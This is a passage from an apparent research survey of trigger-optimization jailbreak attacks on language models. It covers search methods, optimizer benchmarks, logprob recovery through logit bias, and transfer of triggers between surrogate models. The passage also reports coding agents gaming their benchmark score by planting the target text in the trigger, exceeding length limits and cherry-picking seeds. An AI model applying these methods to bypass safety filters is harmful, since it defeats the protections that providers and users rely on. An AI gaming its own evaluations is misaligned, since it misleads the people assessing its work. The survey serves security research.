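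*An Accelerated Directional Derivative Method for Smooth Stochastic Convex Optimization* (2018) gives a bound without the factor of $d$ for one setting, so the factor is not universal even in theory.

### Why the penalty does not carry over to token swaps

These results assume a convex loss, in which every local minimum is a global minimum, and an input that can change by arbitrarily small amounts. A trigger's loss isn't convex, so gradient methods have no comparable guarantee either. The two-point estimate would also require the searcher to submit embeddings that match no token, which few people can do without the weights.

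More importantly, a token search needs only one swap that lowers the loss, not all 81,920 slopes. Running the model on a swap measures its full effect on the loss, whereas the gradient only gives an estimate, which for "sky" was too low by 2.5. GCG already chooses swaps by these measurements, so a search without gradients loses only the shortlist of candidates that the gradient provides.

The shortlist helps if it contains a larger share of good swaps than a random sample does. Suppose, for illustration, that 1% of random swaps lower the loss and 3% of shortlisted swaps do. A search that tests 128 candidates per step will find an improvement in 72% of steps with random swaps and 98% with the shortlist. Later in the search, when improvements are ten times rarer, the chances fall to 12% and 32%. In this example, the gradient cuts the number of tests needed by roughly a factor of three, however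 many coordinates the embeddings have. It may also find larger improvements, which the example ignores. The real factor doesn't follow from theory, so it has to be measured on actual models.

### Random search

For the Tuesday search, random search starts with five random tokens, tests random changes to them, and keeps the best change if it lowers the loss of "Tuesday is blue".

The version by Andriushchenko and colleagues, as Ben-Tov and Sharif implement it, changes a block of neighbouring tokens at once. The blocks start at four tokens and get shorter as the search goes on, because changing a long block is more likely to destroy the parts of the trigger that already work. Each step tests 128 candidates. After 50 steps without an improvement, the search discards the whole trigger and starts again.

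Andriushchenko and colleagues designed this search for a loss that uses only one number, the logprob of a chosen first token. If that token is "Tuesday", the service has to generate a single token and report the logprob of "Tuesday" in that position. The searcher needs no prefilled reply, no access to the tokenizer and no other logits. This is about the least probability access that can guide a search, and the only difficulty is getting a service to report the chosen token's logprob.

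The first token is a weak target on its own, so Andriushchenko and colleagues placed the request and the trigger inside a long hand-written template and started the search from triggers prepared for each model.

Random search slows down as the trigger gets better. If only one change in 10,000 still lowers the loss, a step with 128 candidates finds one about 1.3% of the time. A search that restarts after 50 steps without improvement then has a 53% chance of restarting even though improvements remain. Restarting is the right choice if the search has reached a dead end, where every available change raises the loss, but the searcher can't tell a dead end from 50 unlucky steps.

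QCG, by Hayase and colleagues, gets around this by keeping the 128 best triggers found so far instead of only one. It tests many single-token changes to the stored triggers, so the search can continue even if one of them stops improving.

### Genetic search

Genetic search also keeps a population of triggers, but combines them. It computes the loss for each trigger, picks parents, favouring those with low losses, and joins the first part of one parent to the last part of another. It then changes a few tokens at random and replaces the worst triggers in the population with the offspring. If the first two tokens of one parent make the model mention a colour, and the last three tokens of another make it name a weekday, a child may inherit both sets of tokens.

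The method only compares triggers to see which has the lower loss, so it works with any loss, including a judge model's score. It works best when different parts of a trigger contribute separately. But tokens often work only in combination, so cutting a trigger between "sun" and "flower" loses the effect of both. The population can also fill up with near-copies of one good trigger. Joining two of these produces nothing new, so the search then depends on random changes alone.

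### Beam search

Beam search builds the trigger from left to right. BEAST, by Sadasivan and colleagues, samples 15 tokens from the target model's predictions for the next token in the user's message. It adds each token to a separate copy of the trigger and computes the loss of the target reply. It then extends each of the 15 partial triggers with 15 more sampled tokens, computes the loss for all 225 results, keeps the 15 with the lowest loss, and repeats this step until the trigger is long enough.

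BEAST proposes candidates using the model's predictions, over the whole vocabulary, for the next token of the user's message, and scores them using the logprobs of a prefilled reply. A chat service normally returns neither, so BEAST needs far more access than a random search with a first-token loss, even though neither method uses gradients. AdvDecoding, by Zhang and colleagues, needs less access than BEAST because it takes its proposals from a small auxiliary model on the searcher's own computer, but it still needs a loss from the target.

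A beam search can't go back and change a token. It chooses early tokens by their effect before later ones exist, so it discards any token that would help only in combination with a later one. It also ends when the trigger reaches its full length. For a 20-token trigger, BEAST makes about 4,500 loss evaluations, compared with 256,000 for a standard GCG run.

### Fourteen optimizers with equal computation

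Ben-Tov and Sharif's benchmark, which ranked HotFlip last and PAL first, also tested these gradient-free methods. Each optimizer was run on Qwen3-8B, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, Gemma-3-12B and Gemma-4-26B, with the same 15 prohibited requests and three random seeds per request, for 180 runs per optimizer and 2,520 in total. Every run optimized a 20-token trigger to lower the cross-entropy of an affirmative opening, and could use at most 3 × 10¹⁷ arithmetic operations.

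The gradient-free optimizers had the following settings. RAL is the version of PAL with random numbers in place of the gradient.

| Optimizer | Source of candidates | Candidates per step | When it stops |
|---|---|---|---|
| RAL | Random tokens at each position | 32 | At the compute limit |
| Random search | Random blocks of up to four tokens | 128 | At the compute limit |
| QCG | Random single-token changes to 128 stored triggers | 1,024 | At the compute limit |
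| BEAST | The target model's own predictions | 225 | After 20 tokens |
| AdvDecoding | An auxiliary model's predictions | 960 | After 20 tokens |

Two average ranks differ statistically significantly if they are more than 1.48 apart. RAL, the strongest gradient-free method, chose its candidates at random, yet its average rank of about 5 was not significantly different from GCG's, which was about 4.5.

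The gradient may still have helped. RAL shares its loop with PAL rather than GCG, so PAL is the closer comparison, and RAL ranked about two places below it, a significant difference. Even this comparison is imperfect, because PAL tested 128 candidates per step and RAL only 32.

The number of candidates tested per step may explain much of RAL's result. On the usual estimate that a backward pass takes as much computation as two forward passes, one GCG step takes as much as 515 loss evaluations, one PAL step 131 and one RAL step 32. 500 steps of GCG therefore take about as much computation as 2,000 steps of PAL or 8,000 of RAL. RAL can make a change after every 32 tests, while GCG makes one per 512. PAL, which combines GCG's gradient with fewer candidates per step, gave better results than either GCG or RAL.

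The benchmark limited computation, not queries. This makes little difference for GCG, PAL and RAL, since nearly all of their computation goes into loss evaluations. But a full run of RAL would make roughly 250,000 loss evaluations, and a searcher who pays for each query may be able to afford only a few thousand. Ben-Tov and Sharif also ranked the optimizers at a thirtieth of the compute limit, or roughly 9,000 loss evaluations for RAL. This ranking agreed only moderately with the final one (rank correlation 0.58). Both beam searches did better at this stage because they reach a low loss quickly, but they were still behind RAL.

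RAL also had more access than most customers of a commercial service, because it submitted token IDs and read the logits of the full prefilled reply. Random search had the same access, because Ben-Tov and Sharif gave every optimizer the same loss instead of the single first-token logprob that Andriushchenko and colleagues had used. The benchmark therefore measures how well search works without gradients, but not how well it works with the logprobs that a typical service returns.

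The ranking was consistent in other respects. It correlated strongly (0.90) with a ranking by how often the attacks worked, as scored by a judge model. Ben-Tov and Sharif repeated the comparison on four embedding models, this time trying to make a passage appear in search results. The correlation between the two rankings was 0.94, and PAL, MAC and GCG again took the first three places.

### A harder target

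An affirmative opening is a fairly easy target because it is already a natural way for a model to begin an answer. *Claudini* (Panfilov, Romov and colleagues, 2026) compared 33 existing methods on a much harder target. The model received only a 15-token trigger, and the goal was to make it output ten tokens drawn at random from its vocabulary. Each run was limited to 10¹⁷ operations.

Here the gradient-free methods did far worse than GCG, which reached an average loss of 4.43 over five open models (the figures appear to be averages per target token). A genetic algorithm by Lapid and colleagues reached 10.51, the random search of Andriushchenko and colleagues 12.33, and BEAST 13.58. A model that guessed uniformly among 32,000 tokens would have a loss of 10.4 per token. On Llama-2-7B, whose vocabulary is that size, GCG ended at 4.2 and random search at 9.8, only slightly better than uniform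 guessing.

Panfilov and colleagues restarted BEAST until it had used up its budget, so stopping early doesn't explain its poor result this time. But they removed the template and the first-token loss that random search was designed to use, and they didn't include RAL. The result is still a reason not to generalize from RAL's tie with GCG. Many random swaps will slightly raise the probability of a target the model might well say anyway, but very few will do so for a random string, so a method that can pick out those few has a much bigger advantage there. An auditor who wants to know whether any input can produce one exact string is closer to the random-string case.

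Rankings also vary among the gradient methods. GCG++, from the same 2024 paper as PAL, averaged 6.83 on the random targets, well behind ordinary GCG.

### How much of the success comes from the search

Lower loss is only useful if the attack works. In the experiment that found little benefit from an attention loss on Gemma-3-12B, Ben-Tov and Sharif also varied other choices one at a time, such as the starting trigger or the template, while keeping MAC as the optimizer. A judge model scored how well each optimized trigger worked on new requests.

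The choice of loss made little difference for triggers optimized on a single request. For example, a loss that pushes the target tokens' logits above all others by a fixed margin scored slightly below plain cross-entropy. Starting from a hand-written trigger instead of a random one more than doubled the median score, but results varied widely from run to run. The template of Andriushchenko and colleagues gave the best results, with every trigger scoring above 60%.

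To test the template without any search, Ben-Tov and Sharif then replaced the optimized trigger with 20 exclamation marks. The exclamation marks scored 2% on their own and 72% inside the template. Optimized triggers raised the template's average by at most about six points. When they optimized each trigger on ten requests at once, two of the variants that used the template scored lower than the template with exclamation marks.

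Most of the success in this setting therefore came from a template written by a person rather than from random search. Anyone who can send the model a message can use that template, without access to logprobs. This result covers one template on one model, and the search would have more room to improve the success rate on a model that resisted the template. Still, a search method's attack success rate means little unless researchers also report the rate for the same template with an unoptimized trigger.

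The same experiment qualifies the weak result for attention losses, which came from triggers optimized on a single request. With ten requests, the attention term raised the median to about 1.5 times that of the plain recipe. A version of cross-entropy that ignores target tokens whose probability is already above 60%, so that the search concentrates on the rest, did the same. Neither gain appeared in a test on single requests.

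### Letting coding agents design the optimizer

Panfilov and colleagues compared the 33 methods to see whether an AI agent, Claude Opus 4.6 running in Anthropic's programming tool Claude Code, could improve on them. The agent had the code and results of all the existing methods and a script that scored any new method using a fixed amount of computation. In each round it studied the earlier results, wrote a new optimizer, tested it, and used the score to decide what to try next. It wrote only the search algorithms, not the triggers. A run needed five graphics cards and a $200 subscription.

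On new random targets, the agent's two best optimizers had an average loss of 1.85, compared with 3.23 for the best existing method. Part of this gap came from tuning. When Panfilov and colleagues tuned the existing methods with a standard program, the best result fell to 2.51 and plain GCG's fell from 4.43 to 3.26, about level with the best untuned method. Ben-Tov and Sharif used mostly published settings, so tuning might well have changed their ranking too. The agent's advantage also varied by model. On Llama-2-7B, its two best optimizers were no better than untuned GCG, even though the agent had developed its methods partly on that model.

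The optimizers did transfer to a different task. Meta-SecAlign-70B is a model trained to resist prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in text the model is processing for someone else. The goal was to make it output one fixed word instead of doing what the user asked. One of the agent's optimizers succeeded in all 50 test cases, while the best tuned version of an existing method succeeded in 82%. However, Panfilov and colleagues submitted the triggers as token numbers, and some might turn into different tokens if converted to text and back, so an attacker limited to plain text might succeed less often.

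They also had the agent work directly against GPT-OSS-Safeguard-20B, an open model from OpenAI that labels messages as safe or unsafe. In two separate runs, the agent developed optimizers that made the model label 75% and 80% of 40 new prohibited requests as safe. The best existing method managed 48%. (An appendix gives 40% for the first run's optimizer instead of 75%, without explaining the difference.)

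The agent invented very little. Its best optimizers for random targets build on ADC, a continuous relaxation method that keeps several mixtures of tokens and gradually narrows each one down to single tokens. The agent added a gradient-rescaling method from another published attack and adjusted the settings. A second agent, based on the model Kimi K2.6, independently arrived at the same combination. GBDA and PEZ also did poorly in this comparison, and ADC's success suggests that this is because of how they return to real tokens, not because they use mixtures. Claude did much worse with less earlier work to build on, reaching a best loss of 2.12 on the development targets when it started with only GCG and an internet connection, compared with 0.12 when it had the whole library.

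The agents also found ways to lower the score without improving the search. A 15-token trigger has room for a ten-token target, and within eight attempts GPT-5.5 was starting the search with the target already in the trigger, as in "Say that Tuesday is blue". Panfilov and colleagues told it to stop. Late in one of the runs against the safeguard model, Claude lengthened the trigger beyond the limit, selected random seeds that happened to work well and started each search from the previous one's best trigger. These changes greatly reduced the loss on the request it was working on but didn't help on new ones.

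Panfilov and colleagues argue that developers of a defence should at least test it against attacks designed in this way. Their argument is strong when the attacker has the weights, given how much even simple tuning improved the older methods. However, all of the agent's best optimizers need gradients, which Panfilov and colleagues give as one reason to expect little serious misuse. The agent itself works from a score, so it could also develop methods that only read the loss. Random and genetic search fell behind on the random targets, and it is unclear whether an agent could close that gap, since Panfilov and colleagues did not try this.

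## Partial probabilities: recovering a loss from a restricted service

Most of the searches described so far need the probability of a reply that the searcher chooses, which commercial services rarely report. But many services return more than bare text, though less than full logits. In 2024, researchers showed that the missing probabilities could be recovered by combining two common features of these services. Providers have since blocked the easiest way to do this.

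The most informative partial output is a list of top-k logprobs, which gives the k most likely candidates for each token in the reply and their logprobs. A token outside the top k can become much more likely without the searcher noticing. Suppose k is 20 and the 20th most likely opening word in the Tuesday search has a probability of 0.002. A trigger that raises the probability of "Tuesday" from 0.0002 to 0.001 still leaves it off the list.

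Logit bias is a number that the customer asks the service to add to a chosen token's logit before the softmax. Developers use it to ban a word or to make the model choose among a few fixed answers.

Some services had an echo mode, which returned logprobs for text the customer supplied, so one query could score a whole target reply. With a prefilled reply, the searcher has to score the target one token at a time. Logit bias can't fully replace prefilling because it applies at every position in the reply. A bias large enough to force "Tuesday" in the first position would also force it in the second.

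A seed is a number that fixes the random draws, so the same request tends to give the same reply. This makes two inputs easier to compare, because a difference between their replies is less likely to be due to chance, but it doesn't reveal any probabilities.

*PAL* (Sitawarin, Mu and colleagues, 2024) surveyed what the main services offered at the start of 2024. OpenAI's chat service returned the top five logprobs and accepted logit bias, as did Google's PaLM 2. Cohere's text-generation service returned logprobs for the whole vocabulary. Anthropic's service and Google's newer Gemini offered neither logprobs nor logit bias.

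### Revealing a hidden token with logit bias

To get the logprob of a token $y$ that is too unlikely to appear on the list, the searcher asks the service to add a bias $b$ to the token's logit. This pushes $y$ onto the list, and the searcher then corrects the returned logprob for the bias.

The correction uses a reference token $r$ that is on the list with and without the bias, usually the most likely token. Let $p$ be the original probabilities and $p'$ the probabilities with the bias. The bias changes the denominator of the softmax, but $y$ and $r$ share that denominator, so it cancels when one probability is divided by the other:

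$$\frac{p'(y)}{p'(r)} = \frac{e^{z_y + b}}{e^{z_r}} = e^{b}\,\frac{p(y)}{p(r)}$$

Taking logarithms and rearranging gives

$$\log p(y) = \log p'(y) - b + \log p(r) - \log p'(r)$$

The searcher chose $b$ and can read the other three terms on the right from two queries, one with the bias and one without.

For example, suppose the searcher wants the model to begin with "Blue", which has a probability of one in a million, and the most likely opening is "Monday", with a probability of 0.4. A bias of 10 multiplies the weight of "Blue" by $e^{10}$, or about 22,026. After the softmax, "Blue" has a probability of about 0.022 and "Monday" has dropped to 0.391. Subtracting the bias from the new logprob of "Blue" and adding back the drop in the logprob of "Monday" gives −3.84 − 10 − 0.92 + 0.94 = −13.82, which is the natural logarithm of one in a million.

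A token with a probability of 0.022 might still be too unlikely to appear in a list of the top five. Sitawarin and colleagues suggest a bias of around 30, which would make "Blue" almost certain. "Monday" would then have a probability of about four in a hundred million, but it would still rank second, because the bias shrinks every probability except that of "Blue" by the same factor. The method therefore works with any service that accepts logit bias, applies it before computing logprobs, and returns logprobs for at least the top two tokens.

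In practice the result is a little noisy. The formula combines numbers from two queries, and Sitawarin and colleagues found that OpenAI's service did not always give the same answer to the same request.

### What one step of a search costs

Two queries per token add up over a search. Sitawarin and colleagues used target replies averaging about 18 tokens, and their PAL attack compared 32 candidate triggers on the target model at each step. Computing every loss in full would take 2 × 18 × 32 = 1,152 queries per step, so a budget of 25,000 queries would allow only 21 steps, whereas GCG normally runs for 500.

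The cost depends heavily on what the service returns. The table applies the same budget, candidates and target length to three kinds of service.

| What the service offers | Queries per candidate | Queries per step | Full steps within 25,000 queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top-five logprobs and logit bias | 36 | 1,152 | 21 |
| Logprobs for the whole vocabulary | 18 | 576 | 43 |
| Echo mode with logprobs | 1 | 32 | 781 |

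The first row is a worst case, since the searcher can skip the biased query whenever the target token is already on the list.

Most of the saving in PAL comes from dropping bad candidates early. The search scores a candidate one token at a time and stops as soon as the model's most likely token differs from the target token. If the most likely first token is still "Monday", there is little reason to query the probability of "blue" after "Tuesday is". The search then compares only the candidates that matched the target for the most tokens.

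Suppose 28 of the 32 candidates fail at the first token, and the other four match five tokens before failing at the sixth. The step then takes at most 104 queries instead of 1,152, and the budget lasts for 240 steps.

The shortcut can discard the better trigger. Suppose one trigger gives "Tuesday" a probability of 51%, "is" 60% and "blue" only 0.01%. Another gives "Tuesday" 45%, just behind "Monday" at 46%, but then gives "is" 90% and "blue" 50%. The second trigger produces the full target about one time in five, and the first about three times in 100,000. The search keeps the first because, when the model picks the most likely token at each step, its reply matches the first two target tokens instead of none. Sitawarin and colleagues accept this risk because the shortcut saves many queries.

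Tests of RAL, the random-swap version of PAL, best show how far a search can get with these partial probabilities alone. RAL attacked Llama-2-7B as if the model were behind OpenAI's service, with only five logprobs and logit bias available. Within 25,000 queries per request, it drew harmful replies to 26% of 50 prohibited requests, as judged by two of the researchers, but drew the exact target opening for only 10%. The full PAL attack, which also uses a proxy model, often needed far fewer queries than its budget allowed. Without further training of the proxy, the median successful attack took about 1,100 queries on one version of GPT-3.5-Turbo and 1,600 on another.

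The number of queries is a poor guide to the price, though. Each PAL query contained 40 to 50 tokens and usually returned only one, so all 25,000 queries cost about $1.45 in fees for GPT-3.5-Turbo. Renting a graphics card for the proxy raised the total to $3.60. A rival method that worked only from text averaged 92 queries when run to its limit but cost $5.34, mostly because of the fees for using GPT-4 to judge the replies.

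### Recovering logits without logprobs

A provider might respond by withholding logprobs but keeping logit bias. *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* (Carlini, Paleka et al., 2024) showed that the logprobs can still be recovered, though this takes more queries.

Carlini and colleagues were trying to copy part of the model, not to optimize an input. Someone with complete sets of logits for enough prompts can work out the length of the final vector that the model converts into logits, and then the weights of the layer that does the conversion, up to a linear transformation. With OpenAI's permission, they did this to two of its older models, ada and babbage, for less than $20. They also found the vector length for GPT-3.5-Turbo, which OpenAI confirmed but asked them not to publish.

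To get the logits without logprobs, they set the temperature, which controls how random the replies are, to zero. The model then always writes the token with the highest logit. If a bias of 12.5 on "Blue" still leaves "Monday" as the reply and a bias of 25 changes it to "Blue", the gap between their logits must lie between 12.5 and 25. They then try the midpoint, halving the range with each query. In the example above, the true gap is 12.9. Starting from a range of 0 to 100, ten queries determine the gap to within 0.1.

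Doing this for several tokens at once is more efficient because each reply then gives information about all of them. The table shows how many bits of precision each method achieved in recovering the logits, where more bits mean a closer match to the true values.

| What the service returns | Method | Bits of precision | Queries per logit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top five logprobs | Compare four tokens with a reference token | 23.0 | 0.25 |
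| Top five logprobs | Solve for five tokens together | 11.5 | 0.64 |
| Top logprob only, with a bias of 0 or −1 | Measure the change in the top token | 6.1 | 1.0 |
| Text only, with logit bias | Binary search, one token at a time | 7.2 | 10.0 |
| Text only, with logit bias | Search many tokens together | 15.7 | 5.4 |
| Text only, with logit bias | The same, with biases that make each token about equally likely to win | 18.0 | 3.7 |

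The method for a single logprob is imprecise because it measures a very small effect. Lowering the logit of "Blue" by 1 moves some of its probability to the other tokens, including "Monday". But "Blue" had a probability of only one in a million, so the logprob of "Monday" rises by about 0.0000006. Rounding in the reported value can hide a change of that size.

Carlini and colleagues also proved a lower bound on the number of queries any method needs without logprobs. If a logit can lie anywhere in a range of width $B$ with equal probability, finding it to within $\varepsilon$ takes $\log_2(B/\varepsilon)$ bits of information. A reply that is one of $l$ possible tokens gives at most $\log_2 l$ bits. Recovering all $l$ logits therefore takes at least

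$$\frac{l \,\log_2(B/\varepsilon)}{\log_2 l}$$

queries. OpenAI let customers bias at most 300 tokens per query, which replaces the denominator with $\log_2 300$, or about 8.2. With a range of 100 and 18 bits of precision, the bound is about 3.0 queries per logit, and the best method used 3.7. Real logits are not spread evenly over a range, as the bound assumes, so a method that exploited their actual distribution might do better.

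A trigger search would benefit much less from these savings. Extraction needs thousands of logits for the same prompt, so one reply can help determine hundreds of them. A trigger search needs the logit of only one target token at each position of the reply, and then has to start again with the next trigger. For a single unknown logit, each reply reveals only whether the biased token was chosen, which is at most one bit. At ten queries per token, a full step with 18 target tokens and 32 candidates would take 5,760 queries, and a budget of 25,000 would run out during the fifth step. Dropping bad candidates early would also help, but the search would still need about five times as many queries per token as with logprobs.

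### How providers responded

Carlini and colleagues told the affected providers before publishing, and OpenAI and Google changed their services. OpenAI stopped logit bias from affecting the top logprobs it reports. This broke the recovery formula, because a biased query no longer shows $p'(y)$ or $p'(r)$, but it did not stop binary search, which doesn't use logprobs.

OpenAI had already stopped customers from using echo mode and logprobs together in 2023, which removed the most efficient way to score a whole reply.

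Developers have legitimate uses for logit bias, so instead of the simpler fix of removing it, Carlini and colleagues suggested replacing it with a list of banned tokens, or letting customers use logit bias or logprobs but not both in the same query. Their attack was about ten times cheaper with both. They also considered limiting the number of biased queries for any one prompt. That might stop someone who needs thousands of logits for a single prompt, but it would do little against a trigger search, which makes only a few dozen queries for each candidate.

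### What services offered in late 2026

OpenAI still documents most of these features. As of November 2026, *Create chat completion*, the technical reference for its chat service, lists up to 20 top logprobs per position, up from five in early 2024, and a logit bias between −100 and 100. OpenAI has deprecated the seed, meaning that it advises against using it, and never guaranteed that a seed would make replies repeatable. Customers can also submit a predicted reply, which speeds up generation when the model writes the same text but does not prefill the answer or return a score for it.

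If the model writes a token outside the 20 most likely, the service reports that token's logprob as −9999. So if OpenAI's 2024 change still applies, a searcher who uses logit bias to force a rare token gets −9999 instead of the token's true logprob.

OpenAI warns that support for the features in its reference varies by model, especially among newer reasoning models, which generate intermediate working before they answer. These models have generally rejected both logprobs and logit bias. GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 return logprobs only with reasoning switched off. According to OpenAI's *Model guidance*, customers can also switch off reasoning on GPT-5.6, but the guide doesn't specify whether it then returns logprobs. Customers can call OpenAI's newer GPT-6.2 models through the same chat service, but these models may not accept every option in the reference.

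At least one model seems to have offered logit bias without logprobs, the combination that allows binary search. In *Temperature in GPT-5 models*, a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, a user who tried the settings one by one reported that the chat version of GPT-5 accepted logit bias and a temperature setting but not logprobs. OpenAI scheduled that model to shut down in July 2026. GPT-6 Astra is more restrictive. LiteLLM, which makes software for sending requests to different providers, reported in September 2026 that OpenAI rejects requests to Astra that set a temperature. Without a temperature of zero, one reply doesn't reliably show which token has the highest logit, so a searcher would have to repeat each query.

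The models that are easiest to search are also being retired. Both versions of GPT-3.5-Turbo that Sitawarin and colleagues attacked have passed their shutdown dates, and GPT-4o, which also returned logprobs, is due to shut down in January 2027.

Other companies differ in whether they offer logit bias and logprobs. In March 2026, Microsoft documented both for OpenAI models on its Azure cloud service, and in May Weights & Biases listed both for its own chat service. By the time of the comparison in *DECK*, Google had added logprobs to at least one Gemini model, but Anthropic still returned none for Claude Sonnet 4.6.

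If a service still returns the top 20 logprobs but no longer lets a logit bias affect them, random search on the first token can work only if the target token is already in the top 20 or a hand-written template puts it there.

### The training loss as a score

Fine-tuning services can also leak information about a model's probabilities. Some providers let customers fine-tune a model, or train it further on their own examples, and report the training loss as the job runs. This loss is usually the cross-entropy of the example replies, the same quantity that a trigger search is meant to lower. Labunets and colleagues (2025) used the reported loss as a noisy score for optimizing inputs to a closed model. Such a score can be noisy because the service may round the loss or average it over several examples, and because training changes the model.

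It is unclear whether this method still works on any major service in late 2026. That depends on which models the provider lets customers fine-tune and how precisely it reports the loss. Removing logprobs from the chat service does not prevent it.

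## Surrogate models: borrowing gradients from another model

Someone who can't compute gradients on the target model can compute them on a surrogate, such as an open model, and then try the resulting trigger on the target. This can work even if the target is a commercial service that returns only text, but the two models have to respond to the trigger in similar ways.

Researchers have used surrogates in three ways, each of which asks something different of the target.

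| Use of the surrogate | Work on the searcher's own computer | Sent to the target | Needed from the target during the search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pure transfer | The whole search | The finished trigger | Nothing |
| Proxy-guided search | Proposing and filtering candidates | The most promising candidates at each step | The loss on a chosen reply |
| Trained generator | Collecting triggers that work on open models and training a model to write similar ones | A batch of generated triggers | Nothing, though the replies show which triggers worked |

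### Universal triggers and later failures

In *Universal Adversarial Triggers for Attacking and Analyzing NLP* (2019), Wallace, Feng and colleagues searched for short token sequences that would force a chosen prediction when added to any input from a dataset. When a model had to judge whether one sentence follows from another, their triggers cut its accuracy from 89.94% to 0.55% on pairs where the second sentence does follow. "Universal" here means that one trigger works on many inputs to the same model. This is separate from transfer to other models, and a trigger can have either property without the other.

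Zou and colleagues claimed both for GCG in 2023. They optimized triggers on Vicuna and related open models, then tried them on commercial chatbots. The triggers succeeded 46% of the time on GPT-4 and 66% on Google's Bard, but only 2% on Claude, according to the summary in *Query-Based Adversarial Prompt Generation* (Hayase, Borevkovic and colleagues, 2024).

Tests on a wider range of models gave the claim little support. In *Universal Adversarial Triggers Are Not Universal*, Meade, Patel and Reddy (2024) optimized three triggers on each of Zou and colleagues' best sets of surrogates and measured how much each trigger raised the rate of harmful replies from 13 open models. Some triggers transferred to MPT-7B-Chat or Guanaco-7B. On Gemma-7B, Llama-2-7B-Chat and one version of Starling-7B, the average increase was zero, even though the test used the same requests as the optimization. Their developers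 had trained all three for safety with preference optimization, which uses comparisons between better and worse replies. Using such models as surrogates did not help either, and triggers did not transfer reliably even between the 7B and 13B versions of Llama-2-Chat.

These results limit the 2023 claim but don't overturn it. Meade and colleagues also reproduced the transfer to GPT-3.5-Turbo but saw little transfer to GPT-4. They point out that OpenAI may have patched its models in the meantime, and they don't deny that transferable triggers exist. The 2025 journal version has a new title, *Investigating Adversarial Trigger Transfer in Large Language Models*, and a new abstract that describes triggers as "not consistently transferable".

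Some of the failures had little to do with transfer, because the triggers barely worked even on the model they were optimized on. When Meade and colleagues optimized triggers directly on Llama-2-13B-Chat, harmful replies from that model rose by only 4 percentage points on average. The setup may also have contributed to this weakness. Llama-2-7B strongly tends to begin its replies with a space token, which GCG's original code left out of the target reply. When Sitawarin and colleagues added the space, GCG's success rate at producing exact strings on that model rose from 56% to 76%.

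Images transfer even less well, although they are easier to optimize. Schaeffer, Valentine and colleagues (2024), in *Failures to Find Transferable Image Jailbreaks Between Vision-Language Models*, studied more than 40 open models that accept images and text. Every image they optimized worked on the model they had optimized it for, usually within 500 gradient steps. Almost none worked on another model, even one with the same image encoder or language model. An image optimized on eight models at once worked on all eight but on none of the others.

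Images transferred only between near-copies. When two models started from identical weights and one also trained on extra data, an image optimized on one raised the judge's score on the other from about 15% to between 40% and 60%, compared with about 87.5% on the model it was optimized on. Further training of the same model also weakened the effect. An image optimized after one pass through the training data scored about 40% after three passes, compared with about 30% without an attack. Images optimized on eight near-copies together transferred strongly to a ninth, unless the ninth had been trained in two stages instead of one.

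The large number of pixels may explain both why images are easy to optimize and why they transfer poorly. An optimizer that can change so many values can exploit quirks of one model that no other model shares, while one limited to a 20-token trigger has fewer ways to do so.

### Why some triggers transfer

Sitawarin and colleagues expected open models to be good surrogates because they resemble each other and commercial models. Many have similar architectures, were trained on text from the same web crawl, or derive from the same parent model. Developers also often train open models on the replies of commercial ones, a form of distillation. Vicuna, for instance, was trained on conversations between people and ChatGPT, which could explain why its triggers worked so much better on GPT-4 than on Claude. Anthropic might also have trained Claude to refuse more reliably, and the 2023 results don't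 distinguish between the two explanations.

Angell, Brinkmann and He (2025), in *Jailbreak Strength and Model Similarity Predict Transferability*, put a number on how alike two models are. They fed 10,000 harmless prompts to each model, recorded its internal representation of each prompt, and listed the 100 prompts with the nearest representations. If $G$ and $G'$ are the sets of neighbour pairs for the two models, their similarity is

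$$m = \frac{|G \cap G'|}{|G \cup G'|}$$

If the models agree on 50 of the 100 neighbours of every prompt, for example, the similarity is 50/150, or 0.33.

They then tested 20 open models on 10,329 jailbreak prompts, made by applying 33 known strategies to 313 requests. In highly similar pairs, a prompt that worked strongly on one model was likely to work on the other. No highly similar pair showed weak transfer. Some dissimilar pairs also showed strong transfer, so a low similarity score doesn't mean a target is safe.

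This correlation could have other causes, so Angell and colleagues also made surrogates more similar to their targets. They trained each surrogate on the target's replies to 52,000 harmless instructions, along with the surrogate's own refusals. For one pair, this raised the similarity from 0.28 to 0.42. In all three pairs they tried, GCG triggers optimized on the trained surrogates transferred better than those optimized on the original surrogates. The training needs only text from the target and no prohibited requests, so a provider that watches for such requests wouldn't notice it. However, all the targets were open models, and a commercial service adds system prompts and filters that the surrogate would not learn from these replies.

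Similar representations help explain which models share a weakness, but not what a successful trigger does inside them. Ball, Hasrati and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Understanding the Transferability of Adversarial Suffixes in Large Language Models*, looked for an answer in the refusal direction, which they computed by subtracting a model's average activations on harmless prompts from its average activations on harmful ones. Let $v$ be this direction, $a$ the activations for a request on its own, and $a'$ the activations for the request with a trigger added. The trigger's push away from refusal is

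$$\Delta = a \cdot v - a' \cdot v$$

If a request scores 10 along the refusal direction on its own and 4 with the trigger, the push is 6.

They ran GCG 100 times on each of 100 requests, which gave 10,000 triggers for each of four small open models, and tried the triggers on requests they had not been optimized for. Triggers with a larger push succeeded more often on all four models. With other features at their averages, one standard deviation of extra push multiplied the odds of success by about 21 on Qwen-2.5-3B and about 3 on Llama-3.2-1B. On Vicuna, the request's position along the refusal direction mattered more than the push. Similarity in meaning between the two requests explained at most 5% of the variation in success.

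To test whether the push causes success, Ball and colleagues added a reward for it to GCG's loss on Llama-3.2-1B. The best of six settings raised successes from 552 to 855 out of 40,000 trigger-request combinations (1.4% to 2.1%), but the strongest settings produced fewer successes than plain GCG. This supports a causal role for the push, though the absolute gain on this model was small.

Most of this evidence concerns transfer between requests on one model. Between models, Ball and colleagues found that triggers from Llama-3.2-1B worked on Qwen-2.5-3B more often than the reverse. They found that push again predicted success from Llama to Qwen, but had too few successes from Qwen to Llama to analyze. A 2023 paper, *Why do universal adversarial attacks work on large language models?*, had proposed a different explanation, that a trigger's embedding lies close to that of the target text, so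 the model treats apparent gibberish as meaningful. It left transfer between models as an open problem.

Optimizing on several models at once should favour triggers that exploit what the models share. But adding up GCG's gradients requires a common tokenizer, because each gradient entry must correspond to the same token in every model. Meade and colleagues could not combine Gemma or Starling with Llama-2 for this reason. The image experiments suggest that the surrogates' similarity to the target matters more than their number.

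### Why a failed transfer proves little

Hayase and colleagues compared methods for making Vicuna-7B output exact prohibited strings. With Vicuna-13B as the surrogate, pure transfer never succeeded. When they used the same surrogate to propose candidates but measured the loss on the target, they succeeded on 38.8% of the strings. The success rate was 79.1% when Vicuna-7B served as its own surrogate. Someone who had tried only pure transfer might have called the model robust.

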